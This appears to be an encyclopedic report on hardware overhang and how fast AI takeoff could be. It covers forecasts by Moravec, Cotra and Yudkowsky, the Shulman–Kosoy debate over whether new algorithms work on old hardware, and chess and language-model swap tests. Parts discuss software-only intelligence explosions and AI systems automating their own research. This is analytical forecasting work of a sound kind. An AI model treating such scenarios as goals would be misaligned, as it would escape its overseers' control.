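# Hardware overhang and AI takeoff: do new algorithms work on old hardware?

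## Hardware overhang, takeoff and the question in dispute

Hardware overhang is a situation in which enough computing power exists for a task but the software to use it well does not. The term comes from artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting, where it matters because programmers could install the missing software, once it is written, on machines already in data centres, without waiting for anyone to build more. Whether this is realistic depends on where better software comes from. Some forecasters treat software as a separate source of progress that can advance a long way on existing computers. Others think that programmers mostly learn to exploit each new generation of machines, and that much of what they invent would have been nearly useless on the machines of ten or twenty years earlier.

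### Compute, algorithms and the cost of training

Compute is the amount of calculation used to develop, train or run a program. Researchers often measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication, and they measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second. A computer that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 10²¹ FLOP in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Because the quantities are so large and the estimates so rough, forecasters usually compare them by orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP are three orders of magnitude apart.

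An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and two algorithms for the same problem can need very different amounts of compute. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program can read from the top, which may take a million steps. It can also check the middle name, discard the half of the list that cannot contain the name it is looking for, and repeat, which takes about twenty steps. Software progress means gains like this, where a program gets the same result from less compute or a better result from the same compute.

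Most current AI systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train the network by running it on a huge body of examples and adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. They or their customers then run the finished network, and each use takes a little more compute. Training uses far more compute than running a single copy. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, training the language model GPT-3 on the sort of medium-sized computer that can run it would have taken tens to hundreds of years.

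In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) expected manufacturers to train robot software on factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that fit inside a robot, and then copy the results into large numbers of robots with modest processors.

### Two meanings of hardware overhang

Forecasters use "hardware overhang" in two senses, and *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) includes both within a few lines. The first is the one defined above, in which the compute is available but the algorithms are too poor to make good use of it. The second is that creating a network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it, so whoever has just finished training one has enough hardware to run a great many copies at once.

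*Hardware overhang* (AI Impacts, 2018) emphasizes the number of copies in its definition. An overhang exists if, by the time someone develops the software for powerful AI, the world already has enough hardware to run many such systems. There would then probably be a large number of them soon after the first. If the software instead arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

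In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the forum writer devrandom (2024) estimates how many copies of a model could run on the cluster that trained it. The example is Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta trained on about 24,000 chips. One such chip could generate roughly 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per second from the finished model. If one copy needs 40 tokens per second to work at a useful pace, the cluster can run 24,000 × 2,000 / 40 copies, or 1.2 million. The number is so large because training uses so much data. At 40 tokens per second, a single copy would need about 12,000 years to get through the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained the model, so a developer who wants results sooner has to use thousands of chips in parallel.

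The effect of having a million copies is less clear than the arithmetic behind the number. Readers of devrandom's post objected that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that a large organisation gets more work done than one person without being much cleverer. Others replied that if one copy learns something useful, its owner can pass the improvement to all of them, which no human workforce can do. The number of copies is also uncertain. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, that OpenAI's hardware could support about 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, and only for tasks that models could do at the time. Dividing the same hardware's computing speed by a common estimate of the human brain's gives about 100,000. The size of this kind of overhang therefore depends heavily on how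 much compute it takes to do one worker's thinking, which depends partly on software.

Either meaning can apply without the other. Even with the best possible algorithms, a developer would have hardware left over for copies once training ended. Poor algorithms could also leave hardware underused even if running a system took as much computation as training it. Experiments that run new algorithms on old hardware bear mainly on the meaning that concerns poor software, which is how this report uses "hardware overhang" from here on unless it mentions copies.

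*Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is empty to call existing hardware "sufficient for human-level AI", because very little hardware would be sufficient with arbitrarily good methods. One reader answered that the idea makes sense if it refers to insights within reach, meaning that researchers may be one or a few findable ideas away from building human-level AI with much less compute than the largest training runs already use. That seems right. A proof that some ideal program would run on a small computer therefore settles little, because the question is whether people are likely to find such a program before hardware improves so much that they no longer need it.

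### Why overhang matters to takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the dispute is over how fast this happens. People also disagree about when takeoff starts. Contributors to the same LessWrong discussion point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the topic well known, measured takeoff from the point when human-level AI exists, whereas the AI researcher Paul Christiano counts the acceleration that weaker systems cause before then. People who agree on the course of events can therefore still disagree about whether the takeoff was fast.

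Hardware overhang matters to takeoff because new chips need factories, which take years to build, while a new program can spread over existing machines in days. If better software alone could get much more out of those machines, AI could make a large jump without new chips.

Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman worked out one version of this in a talk that Sandberg (2010) summarised in *Why early singularities are softer*. ("Singularity" is an older word for the upheaval that would follow once AI could improve itself.) If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can barely afford to run it, on something close to the largest computer available. Little capacity remains for extra or faster copies, so further growth has to wait for more hardware. If ideas are the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving for years past the necessary level while researchers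 look for the missing insight. Once they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones, and the takeoff can be abrupt. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly smooth transition, while pessimists should expect a late and sharp one. They thought a late but smooth transition was hard to defend.

More recent versions add a feedback loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concerns AI systems that take over AI research and write better AI software, which then does better research. This could lead to a software-only acceleration, in which better software drives fast AI progress while the stock of hardware stays fixed. The acceleration can go far only if the machines that exist at the time can run much better software.

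Sandberg and Shulman's pessimistic scenario assumes that hardware and ideas advance independently, so hardware can improve quickly while ideas stand still. If bigger computers lead researchers to new ideas, by allowing more experiments and making new methods worth trying, then a long period of improving hardware and stagnant software is less likely, and so is a large overhang at the end of it.

### The forecasts behind the dispute

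The disagreement predates the term "hardware overhang". In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. In present terms, McCarthy believed in a very large hardware overhang. Moravec, who was trying to make a computer see in stereo at the time, concluded that the machine was far too weak even for that.

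In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec turned this conviction into a forecast. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its function well and robot vision programs did something similar. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times per second. A program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. Moravec used the number of neurons to scale this up to the whole brain and arrived at 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second. He then extrapolated the historical fall in the price of computing and found that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. Critics often give his date as 2010, but that was his date for supercomputers. By 2004, as Moravec noted, several supercomputers had passed 10 trillion operations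 per second, but none of them was running anything like a human mind. One was a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh machines that cost about six million dollars.

In Filan's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, said that such forecasts dealt with the cost of running a program as capable as the brain but underestimated the cost of finding it. She had released her own forecast, known as the "biological anchors" report, with *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and a warning that the numbers were still in flux. The forecast concerns "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's.

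Cotra took the brain's speed to be about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly one operation per second for each connection between neurons. She added one order of magnitude because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. That gave her the cost of running the system. For the cost of training it with the methods of 2020 she used six reference points, or anchors, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out in detail:

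- One anchor is the computation that a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds gives 10²⁴ FLOP, but Cotra thought this far too low and settled on a median near 10²⁸.
- Three anchors start from a neural network of about the brain's size and use observed trends to estimate how much data it would need. They differ in how long the system must wait to learn whether a change in its behaviour helped, from seconds to years, and their central values run from about 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP.
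- Another combines the brain's speed with the number of bytes in the human genome, and comes out near 10³³.
- The highest is the computation of all nervous systems over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹.

By Cotra's own account, the possible answers spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Her distinction between running a system and training it is still important. In 2020 a Japanese supercomputer could perform 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, enough to run about ten copies of the system she had in mind. Training it with 10³⁰ FLOP, a low figure for a brain-sized network, would have taken the same machine about 300,000 years.

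To convert compute requirements into dates, Cotra extrapolated three trends. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and developers would spend more and more on single training runs, up to one per cent of the largest country's economic output. The median estimate was about 2050, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later judged too late. On these assumptions, software and cheaper hardware contribute about equally, since each cuts the cost of training tenfold in roughly eight years. Cotra extrapolated them separately, but if software progress depends on hardware progress, slower hardware progress would slow both.

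Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the hardware needed for human-level AI depends on how much people know about building it, and that nobody can graph either the growth of that knowledge or its effect on the hardware required. In his view, the brain's use of computation is no guide to how much an AI will need, because an AI will use computation differently. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers from this that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

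Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that better algorithms just reduce the compute needed at a steady rate. If software progress did only that, he wrote, 2006 techniques should be able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players in the 2010s. He found this absurd. He expected researchers to reach human-level AI by a quite different route, probably one that needed less compute.

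His example puts an old method on new hardware. The opposite experiment, running a recent program on a computer from twenty years ago, is more informative about overhang. If the program does well, the old computer had capacity that nobody at the time knew how to use, and today's data centres may have similar unused capacity. If it does badly, that program at least would not have unlocked any unused capacity in the old computer, and some of its value comes from how well it suits larger ones. Shulman, replying to Yudkowsky's essay in 2021, argued that a good deal of software progress depends on hardware in this way. The question in dispute is whether the failure of new algorithms on old hardware would mean that software progress is mostly a consequence of hardware progress.

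## The argument that software follows hardware

Carl Shulman's defence of hardware-based forecasting received the most votes of the 144 comments on Yudkowsky's LessWrong essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Astral Codex Ten describes Shulman as an independent researcher with links to Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute. Shulman named three inputs to AI progress: compute, human work on software, and time, since some steps have to wait for others. He advised forecasters to use all three but to give compute "pride of place", because it had changed more than the others and he thought it was also behind many of the gains that people attribute to software.

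### From hardware growth to software gains

Shulman's first reason for looking to hardware to explain AI progress was that compute for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude since the field began, while human labour in the field has grown by only a few.

Shulman's second point was that compute improves software. More compute raises performance directly when a program searches further ahead or a developer trains a larger network. It also helps indirectly, by letting researchers run more experiments. Chess programmers can use it to refine the evaluation function, the formula a program uses to judge a position. Some methods become attractive only when compute is plentiful. Neural networks, for example, had existed for decades before fast graphics chips made large ones practical. Anyone comparing programs from two eras would count all this as better software, though on Shulman's account much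 of it would not have happened without better hardware.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Epoch AI finding that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Their fuller model of AI research expresses Shulman's indirect channel mathematically, with experimental compute and human labour both as inputs to better algorithms.

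Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, found a gap in the comparison between compute and labour. Labour is a rate of work, and the algorithms it produces accumulate. If a hundred researchers work for thirty years, the labour input stays constant, but the field ends up with thirty years' worth of new algorithms. Software can therefore progress a great deal even when the number of researchers grows slowly.

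Cunningham and colleagues apply a standard economic formula to AI: Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β). Here A is the efficiency of the best algorithms, Ȧ is the speed at which it improves, L is labour, and λ and β are constants. With L fixed, A keeps rising, as Kosoy said. But in the industries that economists have studied, β is well above zero, which means that ideas get harder to find, so a fixed workforce produces a smaller percentage gain each year. Software can then improve exponentially only if some input keeps growing. Labour has grown a little and experimental compute a lot, so the formula is consistent with Shulman's view even though it supports Kosoy's objection.

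Shulman accepted that one cannot tell which of two inputs matters more if they always rise together, but he thought other evidence could separate their effects. Some of it comes from swap tests, which run a new program on old hardware, an old program on new hardware, or both; Christiano had recently commissioned one with chess programs. Shulman also listed studies by AI Impacts, OpenAI and the researcher Neil Thompson, and data from Tamay Besiroglu on how well compute and labour each predict results in individual papers and subfields. Sudden changes in hardware also provide evidence, such as the arrival of general-purpose computing on graphics chips and the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors could run faster without making a chip hotter. In Shulman's reading, both hardware and software contribute, but these sources mostly show a larger contribution from hardware when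 improvement is measured in orders of magnitude. He thought the difference was greater still if hardware also gets credit for the software it made possible.

Charlie Steiner, another reader, pointed out that a fixed chess program needs exponentially more compute for each steady gain in strength. Cheap compute might therefore add little strength, and its falling price does not prove that hardware drives progress. In a two-sentence comment further down, Shulman replied with the remark central to this subject, that "new algorithms also don't work well on old hardware". He took this as evidence for Christiano's view that much software work consists of adapting programs to use the scale of new machines.

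On a modern computer, a modern program beats a twenty-year-old one by a wide margin. If the margin shrinks when both run on a twenty-year-old computer, much of what looks like software progress depends on having a large machine. The modern program's developers were presumably fitting it to the machines they had. This is software adaptation, which would be worth little on smaller computers. Since nobody could have benefited from that work before the larger machines existed, hardware should get the credit for it.

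An experiment can show only the shrinking margin, not how the programmers came to write the new program or who deserves the credit. For example, Hippke reported in *Measuring hardware overhang* that neural-network chess programs are less suited to slow machines than a conventional program is, and that the oldest machines may be unable to run the larger networks at all.

### Kosoy's objection and Xu's compute ranges

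If hardware explains most progress, an old method given much more hardware should perform almost as well as a new one. Kosoy doubted that it would, and asked about three pairs of methods.

Alpha–beta pruning probably could not match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute. This classic way to search a game looks ahead through possible moves and skips those that cannot affect the program's choice. A Go player has roughly 250 legal moves at each turn, so the number of positions grows very quickly with each move the program looks ahead. Even when the pruning works perfectly, a computer a thousand times as fast can look only about two and a half moves further ahead.

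Kosoy also asked whether support vector machines, a 1990s technique that classifies examples by finding the boundary that best separates them, could match the best image recognition with the same training data. Extra compute soon stops helping, because once the program has found the best boundary it has nothing left to calculate. Her last example was Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that no amount of compute could turn into GPT-3, because it worked by recognising keywords and turning the user's statements into questions.

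The alignment researcher Mark Xu replied with a model that accepts all three examples. In his view, every algorithm improves with more compute up to some range, beyond which the returns fall steeply. At the small amounts of compute where an old algorithm still improves, old and new algorithms perform about equally well. Xu guessed that using AlphaGo's methods instead of alpha–beta at that scale might help about as much as a tenfold increase in compute, though he said he had no idea whether this was true. New algorithms use compute somewhat more efficiently, but they also keep improving at amounts of compute where the old ones have stalled.

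Suppose an old method stops improving at a million units of compute and a new one at a trillion. Below a million, the new method needs a tenth as much compute for the same result. Xu would credit software with that factor of ten. He would count the improvement between a million and a trillion as mainly hardware progress, even though the new algorithm was needed to "unlock" the compute. He thought the studies Shulman had mentioned were decent evidence that the efficiency factor is smaller than the historical growth in compute, so he concluded that most progress had come from compute.

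As an example, Xu pointed to graphs from OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which compares two neural network designs trained on the same text. The older design, the LSTM, processes a passage one token at a time and carries forward a compressed record of what came before. The newer one, the Transformer, is the design behind GPT-3 and can directly access every earlier token in the passage. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did, but did worse on later tokens, where there is more preceding text to use. This fits Xu's view that an old design can use only so much of what it is given. It is weaker evidence about compute, because the graphs compare networks with the same number of parameters, which may have needed different amounts of compute to train.

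### Does one curve run through different algorithms?

As Kosoy restated it, the model implies that algorithmic innovation is hardly ever the bottleneck, because researchers find the best algorithm for a given amount of compute fairly soon after that compute becomes available. It also implies that performance varies smoothly with compute, provided one uses the best algorithm for each amount. She found this smoothness "really suspicious", since it would have to hold across very different algorithms.

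Smooth improvement with compute is well documented within a single family of algorithms. Kaplan and colleagues found that a Transformer's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls by about 11 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute, and some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. But those curves cover only Transformers. To answer Kosoy, someone would have to show that the curve for Transformers continues the curve for whatever preceded them, and that the next design will continue it again. Because researchers drop a method when a better one appears, the best results on record can only improve, but this selection doesn't guarantee that they improve smoothly.

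Xu answered that algorithms improve at a fairly steady rate. A unit of compute in some future year would achieve as much as N units in 2020, with N growing roughly exponentially. When current methods stall, the next ones should still be better by a predictable ratio. Kosoy replied that this ratio may not exist. If the methods of 2020 stop improving before they reach the performance in question, no realistic amount of compute with those methods is equivalent to the compute the new method uses. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough to build transformative AI with 2020 methods. Kosoy answered that she was asking what the number meant, not how large it was.

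"Ten times as efficient" has a clear meaning at any level of performance that both methods can reach. Beyond the old method's range, the comparison requires extending the old curve past the point where the method stopped following it, and that extension is an assumption about what future algorithms will do.

The other half of the model, that good algorithms arrive soon after the compute, doesn't specify how soon. Astral Codex Ten summed up Shulman's position as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear". Another commenter, gwern, defended Moravec similarly, arguing that serious research can begin only once the compute exists and then takes time to produce results. Kosoy objected that on Xu's model the results should come quickly, yet Moravec's threshold for the brain had already been passed and there was still no human-level AI. The length of the delay matters because a hardware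 overhang builds up while it lasts. A ten-year delay would be consistent with Astral Codex Ten's summary and would still allow a large overhang.

### Best measured, largest cause, or in step?

People who emphasize hardware may be claiming that it is the best-measured input, that it is the largest cause of progress, or that software advances in step with it. Shulman complained that Yudkowsky's dialogue moved from "hardware is not the only factor" to "hardware is not very important". It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude from good data about hardware that hardware explains nearly everything.

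Compute is clearly the best-measured input. FLOP are easy to count, unlike ideas, so people would chart compute however much it mattered. But as the commenter adamShimi observed, compute may be the next best thing forecasters have and still be a poor guide.

Hardware's faster growth is not enough to show that it is the largest cause. One also has to know how much each input adds when it grows, which economists express as an elasticity, the percentage change in a result from a one per cent change in an input. Suppose compute grows by six orders of magnitude and research labour by two. If the elasticity of capability is 1 for compute and 4 for labour, compute adds six orders of magnitude of capability and labour adds eight, so labour contributes more despite growing more slowly. Shulman knew this, so he appealed to experiments as well as growth rates. However, when a gain in those experiments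 needs both inputs, it is difficult to decide how much of it to attribute to each.

### Dividing a gain between two necessary inputs

Studies of AI progress commonly assume that capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, C = A × T. Researchers measure C and T, divide C by T, and call the result software progress. Cunningham and colleagues think this rule is wrong for AI. They rely on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), whose comparisons of old and new language-model designs indicate that algorithmic progress has largely favoured large scales. A new method that favours large scales is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its advantage changes with the amount of compute.

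*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a straight line to relate capability to the logarithm of compute. Better algorithms help equally at every scale if they raise the whole line, but help large projects more if they make it steeper. The paper's estimates assume the line only rises, and it notes that this choice matters especially for debates about rapid progress on fixed hardware.

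For an extreme case of dependence on scale, Cunningham and colleagues suggest C = min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then help only while there is more compute than the algorithms can already exploit. An even stricter rule is C = min(A, T), under which neither input can make up for a shortage of the other. With A and T both rising from 10 to 1,000, the three rules give these results:

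| Rule for capability | Old program, old hardware | Old program, new hardware | New program, old hardware | New program, new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A × T | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| min(A, T) × T | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| min(A, T) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

Under simple multiplication, the new hardware and the new program each contribute a factor of 100, whichever comes first. Under min(A, T) × T, the order matters. If the hardware arrives first, it contributes a factor of 100 and the program then contributes another 100. If the program arrives first, it contributes nothing, and the hardware then appears to contribute the entire factor of 10,000. The two rules give different results only for the new program on old hardware, so only that half of a swap test can tell them apart, which is why Shulman's remark is worth testing.

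Under min(A, T), whichever input improves last seems to produce the whole gain. Kosoy and Shulman would then both be right about the facts. No amount of new hardware would improve the old program's performance, and the new program would perform no better than the old one on the old machine.

So Xu is choosing an accounting convention when he counts the "unlocked" gain as hardware progress. Someone else could credit hardware only with what it would have done for the old program, and software with everything else. By that convention, nearly all of the improvement from Eliza to GPT-3 came from software. Christiano found the same ambiguity in the chess results, where hardware looked more important for reaching the playing strength of 1995 and software for reaching that of 2015. One could also average the credit over the two orders in which hardware and software could have improved, which game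 theorists call the Shapley value. For min(A, T) × T, this gives hardware three of the four orders of magnitude and software one, but averaging is also a convention.

A forecaster doesn't need to divide credit between algorithms and compute, and can instead ask what would happen if one of them stopped growing. Under min(A, T) × T, if compute stops at some value of T, capability can never exceed T², however good the algorithms become. If algorithms stop improving instead, capability continues to rise in proportion to compute. Under simple multiplication, capability also keeps rising with compute when algorithms stop improving, but it has no ceiling when compute stops growing.

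Shulman's position can also be read as a causal claim that larger computers reliably lead researchers to the algorithms that suit them. If so, whoever supplies the computers brings about the gains in both hardware and software. But the failure of new programs on old machines is poor evidence for this claim, because an idea can be useless on small computers and still take decades to find after large ones exist. An idea can also come before the hardware it needs, as some of the basic methods for training neural networks did. Supporting the causal claim requires comparing when software improved with what was happening to hardware at the time.

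### Does software keep pace with hardware?

Steiner agreed that software adapts to hardware but denied that the two must advance in lockstep, because he thought better software might change the amount of hardware human-level AI needs by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Developments in 2026 give some support to his view that software and hardware can advance at different rates, but they don't support a change that large.

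OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. From 2022 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and from February 2026 by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This change is evidence against steady improvement over time. It is weaker evidence against Xu's curve, which relates performance to compute, because compute may have jumped as well.

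OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, without separating the two, and only in smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more specific account, reconstructed from public hints. It holds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and took advantage of a "compute overhang". If this account is right, hardware and ideas were both ahead of what the company could put into practice, and the gain came when it could use them together. That is hard to describe either as software following hardware or as software progressing by itself.

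Anthropic's recent record is stronger evidence against lockstep. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week study of the company by the evaluation group METR. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance with research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The finding also covers only training compute. AI assistants run on chips too, so hardware may still have contributed through them.

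Software can improve on hardware that does not change. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on standardised hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup over 82 steps. However, the volunteers were tuning their programs to a modern chip, so we can't tell from their record how many of the 82 steps would help on an older machine.

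Researchers can also adapt to having less hardware. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which, short of hardware, produced algorithms that reached frontier performance without frontier compute. Cunningham and colleagues think a similar adaptation to available hardware may explain why algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. While compute was growing quickly, researchers had little reason to look for methods that help at small scales, and they could not have tested methods meant for much larger computers than they had. If compute stopped growing, they might work on making better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

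## Why new algorithms can fail on old machines, and how to measure it

A new program can do badly on an old computer because its method works well only with a great deal of computation, which is the case Shulman had in mind. It can also do badly because it doesn't fit in memory, because the processor lacks an instruction it needs, or because nobody has rewritten it for a machine few people still use. If a few weeks of reprogramming would fix the problem, the failure is not evidence against a hardware overhang.

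### Too little memory

Old computers had slower processors and less memory, and running a program for longer makes up only for the slower processor. The Mephisto Nigel Short, a chess computer from the early 1990s, had a 5 MHz processor and 8 kilobytes of working memory. Modern chess programs keep a hash table, a record of positions they have already analysed, so they don't have to repeat the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position. Ed Schröder, who wrote the Mephisto's software, said in *The future of computer chess* (2025), a thread on the forum TalkChess, that 8 kilobytes might hold only a tiny table for the first three half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn).

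Elsewhere in the thread, Czub described Phoenix Chess, which a hobbyist is writing for the TI-99/4A, a home computer with 32 kilobytes of memory. It consistently beats the only professionally released chess program for that machine, but it can't look more than five half-moves ahead because of the limited memory. It is also so slow that its author considers it virtually unplayable without an emulator that speeds the machine up. Its wins therefore don't show that it would play better than the other program given the same thinking time.

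These computers are very old, and how much memory matters depends on which old computer is chosen. Christopher Whittington, another chess programmer, suggested matching a pre-2005 program against Stockfish, the leading free chess program, with Stockfish's tables limited to 64 kilobytes. The poster syzygy replied that his own computer had 2 gigabytes in 2005, and that a quarter of that would be plenty for the versions of Stockfish before neural networks.

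Endgame tables such as Syzygy seem to strengthen a chess engine more than a larger hash table does. Strength in chess is measured in Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64 per cent, and one rated 400 points higher about 91 per cent. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke put the effect of hash-table size on Stockfish at only a few Elo points. Even the tables of perfect play for endings with up to seven pieces, which take up 140 terabytes, seem to add only about 50 points.

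Memory is a much harder limit for neural networks, because the parameters have to be available for every calculation. *Measuring hardware overhang* notes that 32-bit processors, which most personal computers had until the 2000s, can use at most 4 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needs 140 gigabytes.

### Missing instructions and unsuitable processors

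A vector instruction makes a processor perform the same operation on several numbers at once. This speeds up neural networks a lot, because they mostly multiply and add long lists of numbers. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions in place of their hand-written formula. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reported an improvement of about 90 Elo points, which depended somewhat on the hardware.

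A contributor measured part of that dependence a week later, on a recent Intel server processor. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200813-0539* (2020), Stockfish with the network searched at 78 per cent of its former speed when it used instructions that Intel had designed for neural networks, and at 62 per cent with the oldest instructions in the comparison.

Sometimes the hardware has the feature and only the code is missing. On a Pentium III, a processor from around 2000, the new Stockfish at first examined 38,951 positions per second. Next Chess Move's *Provide vectorized NNUE code for SSE2 and MMX targets* reports that the speed rose to 80,586 after a contributor wrote code for MMX, a set of vector instructions the chip already supported. A swap test run before that change would have attributed the whole slowdown to the old processor, even though the missing code had roughly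 halved the speed. The network may still have been worth using on that chip. In *Stockfish with new NNUE architecture and bigger net released*, kek w (2021) relayed another user's finding that it made Stockfish much stronger on a Pentium III despite the slowdown.

A machine that lacks a feature can also miss out on later improvements that don't use that feature. Lichess, a website that runs Stockfish in the visitor's browser, had to give browsers without vector instructions a version with the old formula. In February 2021 it moved those browsers from Stockfish 12 back to an earlier version, because Stockfish's developers had since adjusted the search to suit the network, and those adjustments made play worse with the old formula.

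Graphics processors (GPUs) are a larger example. They perform thousands of simple operations in parallel, whereas an ordinary processor (CPU) works through complicated instructions mostly one at a time and fetches its data from memory through a narrow channel. This difference is central to Hooker's argument about the history of computing in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She uses "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

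Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each parameter should change during training, in 1963, and others had reinvented it twice by 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with a network design that later became standard for images. But multiplying the large tables of numbers in a deep network required moving data faster than a CPU's memory channel could carry it. Most of the special AI machines of the 1980s did not help, because they were optimised for programs that manipulate logical statements. Deep networks became practical only after researchers in the 2000s tried training them on GPUs, which had been developed for graphics and video games.

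A deep image-recognition network from 2012 is a clear example of a new program that would have been impractical on old hardware, in this case a 1990 workstation. But it doesn't fit well with the view that software follows hardware, because backpropagation and GPUs weren't designed for each other. Hardware determined when backpropagation became useful, but had much less effect on when people thought of it. The longest delay Hooker describes involves Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in 1837 but had difficulty making parts with enough precision. Engineers had to rediscover several of his ideas about a century later.

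Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Large collections of labelled images also appeared shortly before deep networks began to succeed, so GPUs alone don't explain the end of what she calls the lost decades.

New algorithms can also fail on new machines. Hooker cites capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's AI chips, which are optimised for the operations in ordinary networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which generates text by starting from noise and refining a whole passage at once. Today's chips suit Transformers, so researchers may neglect an alternative that would do better on hardware designed for it. If such ideas exist, a comparison of the programs that won on each generation of machines will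 miss them.

### Knowledge that took large computers to produce

Some programs run well on old machines but could not have been trained on them. A commenter on one of Christiano's posts gave the example of KataGo, a free Go program. On a single CPU core, with almost no searching ahead, it reaches a strong amateur rank that older Go programs cannot reach even on large clusters. It can do this because its network was trained on an enormous number of practice games, which required modern hardware to play.

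Developing Stockfish also relies on large computers. Version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, according to Stockfish's announcement. Its developers can train its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built for GPUs. Kominek, another contributor to the TalkChess thread, likened the machines that volunteers lend the project to a supercomputer. He pointed out that the developers could not have made the program on phones, although it runs on them.

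EXO Labs, a company that makes software for running AI on people's own devices, tried a language model on a 1990s PC. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes how the team bought a Pentium II with 128 megabytes of memory on eBay for £118.88. The processor ran at 350 MHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*. A modern compiler led nowhere, so the team turned to one that was 26 years old and adapted a 700-line program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The speeds were:

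| Parameters in the model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 260 thousand | 39.31 |
| 15 million | 1.03 |
| 1 billion (estimate) | 0.0093 |

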